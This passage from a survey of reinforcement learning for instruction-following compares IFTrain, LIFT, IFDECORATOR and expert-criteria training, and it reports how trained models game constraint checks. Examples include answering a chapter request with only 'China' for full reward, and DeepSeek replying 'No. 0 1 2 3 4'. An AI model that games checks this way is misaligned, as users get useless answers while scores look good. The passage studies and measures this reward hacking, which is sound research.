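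Yoon and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and with Tülu-3-8B-DPO. They used 95,373 prompts with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Averaged over these five settings, accuracy on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. But Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts whose constraints a model had satisfied both before and after training. The constraints can't explain this drop, because the model had met the same ones with better answers before training. On prompts whose constraints a model satisfied only after training, quality fell by 2.1 points.

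The damage also shows up on other instruction-following tests. On ComplexBench, Tülu's score on format, the family closest to the training constraints, rose from 51.4% to 55.4%, but its scores on the other three families fell by 4 to 9 points. Across three benchmarks with judged criteria, the trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Qwen3-4B with reasoning, however, improved on most of these measures.

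Leading models show similar behaviour on IFBench. When asked to include exactly five numbers in its response, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three judge models gave that response an average of 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for its answer to the same request without the constraint. A model can therefore score high on IFBench and still behave this way. The example doesn't show that a narrow list of constraints caused the behaviour, because the comparison doesn't cover DeepSeek's training data.

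### Adding a separate reward for quality

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem without changing their list of constraints. They added a reward model, trained on general preferences, to judge whether the response was a good one. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is:

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
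- F = V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score that this reward model gives. A response that breaks every constraint gets no bonus, however good it is.

The table gives the results for Tülu-3-8B-DPO:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| constraint checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

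The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but the IFBench gain shrank from 19 points to fewer than 5. Some of that difference may be due to less training, since the run with the reward model sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16, and its scores come from step 1,100.

The formula may also give too little weight to the constraints. If V is the share of constraints satisfied, a good answer that meets one of four earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, while a poor answer that meets all four earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If V is the number satisfied, the good answer earns 2 and the poor one earns 3.5. The balance between task and constraints therefore depends on how the builder scales V.

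A reward model also takes up memory and computing time. Yoon and colleagues avoid using one by measuring how probable the response is, given the request alone, under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They compare this probability with those of two responses written by the frozen model, one with the constraints and one without. A response whose probability falls between the two gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response above that range gets no bonus, because very repetitive text is also very probable. When they simply rewarded higher probability, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

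With the range in place, average quality across the five settings stayed at 4.6, slightly above the starting level. IFBench accuracy reached 34.6%, preserving a bit less than half of the gain from constraint checks alone. For Tülu-3-8B-DPO, IFBench accuracy was 29.8%, almost the same as with the reward model from Pyatkin and colleagues.

Two quite different remedies both leave this model at about 30% on IFBench. Either remedy could be holding back useful learning, but the similar scores also suggest that much of the original rise to 44.6% depended on neglecting the task. If so, the model improved on unseen constraints partly by transferring a shortcut, since a very short response can satisfy many constraints that it never practised.

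A third remedy is to ask a judge model directly whether the response did what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than RECAST, gives a reward only if the response passes this check and every constraint check. It measures hacking with trap prompts that invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`", and a model that returns exactly `<<title>>` has taken the shortcut.

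Guo and colleagues report that the intent check cut the share of trap prompts on which the model was caught hacking from 14.5% to 7.6%. In a run that used only programs, the share peaked at 65.7%. Adding judged constraints on qualities such as style and coherence, without the intent check, reduced hacking only slightly. Including judged constraints in a taxonomy may therefore not be enough if none of them concerns the task.

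### Making content a constraint

Goldstein and colleagues put the task into the list of constraints instead. In LIFT, the model has to write a document about a given topic, and some of the constraints say what it must cover. The released data uses nine types:

| Type | Checked by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| document structure | code | use the headings in the outline |
| language | code | write in Spanish |
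| keywords | code | use the word "cards" 3–6 times |
| emoji | code | include at least 1 emoji |
| letter case | code | write in uppercase |
| content | judge | discuss the historical significance of *Dogs Playing Poker* |
| tables | judge | compare lymphatic and blood vessels in a table |
| lists | judge | list artists who made variations on *Dogs Playing Poker* |
| code snippets | judge | include Python code that computes reaction rates |

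For a prompt with an outline, the reward is

0.1 × (share of structure constraints satisfied) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints satisfied).

Prompts without an outline have no structure constraints, so the reward is simply the share satisfied.

The 90% weight covers every constraint type except document structure, including keywords, emoji and letter case, so it isn't the weight on content alone. The generator draws code-checked and judged constraints in roughly equal numbers, so the judged types determine a little under half of the total score. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with correct formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero, but by their formula it could score about 0.55 if half of the constraints outside document structure were code-checked. The reward still favours real content, because a model can't get the remaining score without it.

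They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train. Two of the tests in the table are outside both training sets. One is ComplexBench, and the other is AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta with 1,645 prompts and success criteria written by experts. The scores are for Qwen2.5-7B after 180 training steps:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
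| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

Each dataset mainly improved scores on the test that resembles it. On the two outside tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, IFTrain lowered scores and LIFT-Train raised them, but all four changes are small. If each prompt is graded pass or fail, the standard error is about 1.2 points for an AdvancedIF score and about 1.4 for a ComplexBench score. The four changes alone are weak evidence that either dataset helps or harms a model in general.

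The responses are much stronger evidence. Under IFTrain, the median response to held-out prompts from the same dataset shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses earned a reward of at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution that used no word more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and earned the full reward.

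Under LIFT-Train, the median response length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no response under 30 words scored that highly. But a prompt that asks for a document with several sections naturally gets a longer response than a maths question does.

To make the comparison fairer, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on only the LIFT prompts that have no outline. These look more like IFTrain's prompts but still include content constraints. The responses didn't collapse in length, which supports the idea that content constraints protect the task. They don't report how this model did on IFBench, AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, however, and other differences remain:

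- The topics. LIFT asks for documents on subjects from Wikipedia, while IFTrain's constraints accompany general requests, including maths problems.
- The constraints. IFTrain includes several that are easier to meet in a short response, such as never repeating a word. LIFT has no limits on length or on repetition in general.
- Partial credit. The IFTrain run gave the full reward only if a response satisfied every constraint, and almost nothing otherwise. LIFT gives credit for each one, so a long answer with a single mistake loses less.

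The third difference can't be the whole explanation. Yoon and colleagues gave partial credit when they trained on IFTrain and IFEval constraints, and Qwen3-1.7B's average response still shrank from 485 tokens to 152. A cleaner test of content constraints would keep the LIFT prompts without outlines unchanged and leave the content constraints out of the reward in one run.

Content constraints also did little for the skills that IFBench tests. LIFT-Train raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score by 0.8 points, compared with 16.0 for IFTrain. Some of those 16 points may come from responses like "China", but LIFT's constraint types give a model little relevant practice. The only copying they require is of the outline's headings, and the only counting involves keywords and emoji. Learning to explain a painting's significance doesn't help a model alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, so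 training for both abilities requires both kinds of constraint.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture that added some of IFTrain's constraint types to LIFT's. They compared it with their other mixtures only on LIFT-Bench, where overall scores were similar, so it is unclear whether the combination would improve IFBench accuracy without the collapse.

### Criteria written by experts

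LIFT's content constraints come from a language model, while those in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) come from domain experts at Surge AI, a data company. The experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria for a good response. Business writing accounts for 39% of the prompts and scheduling for 22%.

The experts label each criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective, but they have no fixed list of constraint types. What a criterion requires depends on the prompt, so they can include requirements that no template would produce. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginners' vocabulary would fit the wording of the request, but not the user's evident level. The experts therefore restate what the user wants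 and why before writing the criteria.

They also test each criterion on a judge model. The expert grades a sample response and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart" as a violation. The writers fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

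Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, on about 900 of the prompts. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, as judged by GPT-5-mini. The first row of the table gives the average share of criteria satisfied, and the other rows give the share of tasks passed.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, held-out tasks | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn | 34.1% | 40.1% |
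| AdvancedIF, requirements from earlier turns | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |

MultiChallenge tests conversations with several turns. All the training prompts had a single turn, yet the largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many criteria in one prompt (a median of 19) exercises the same skill as keeping track of requirements that build up over a conversation. They haven't tested this explanation, and all the results come from one training run. They inspected responses from before and after training and found no systematic loss of quality, but they don't give a measurement comparable to the judge ratings from Yoon and colleagues.

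These gains are far larger than LIFT-Train's 0.9 points on AdvancedIF, but the difference is weak evidence about who should write the criteria. LIFT-Train's gain was measured on Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without reasoning, and the two studies report quite different starting scores on the benchmark.

AdvancedIF combined the two approaches, using prompts written by people and criteria written by a model. Mehta and colleagues report that this raised another model's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points. The project also trained its own judge, whose agreement with people reached an F1 score of 0.728, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary judge model. The gain could therefore be due as much to better judging as to the criteria.

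Qwen3-4B with reasoning allows a closer comparison, because Yoon and colleagues trained it on the constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. On what appears to be the same single-turn part of AdvancedIF, its score rose 3.5 points, from 41.1% to 44.6%. With their correction for response quality, the gain was 5.1 points. Training on the expert criteria produced a gain of 6.0 points. The starting scores differ by 7 points, so the two studies must have run or judged the test differently. But at least for this model, narrow constraints didn't lower the single-turn score, and most of the apparent advantage of expert criteria is in the multi-turn and system-prompt tests, which Yoon and colleagues didn't run.
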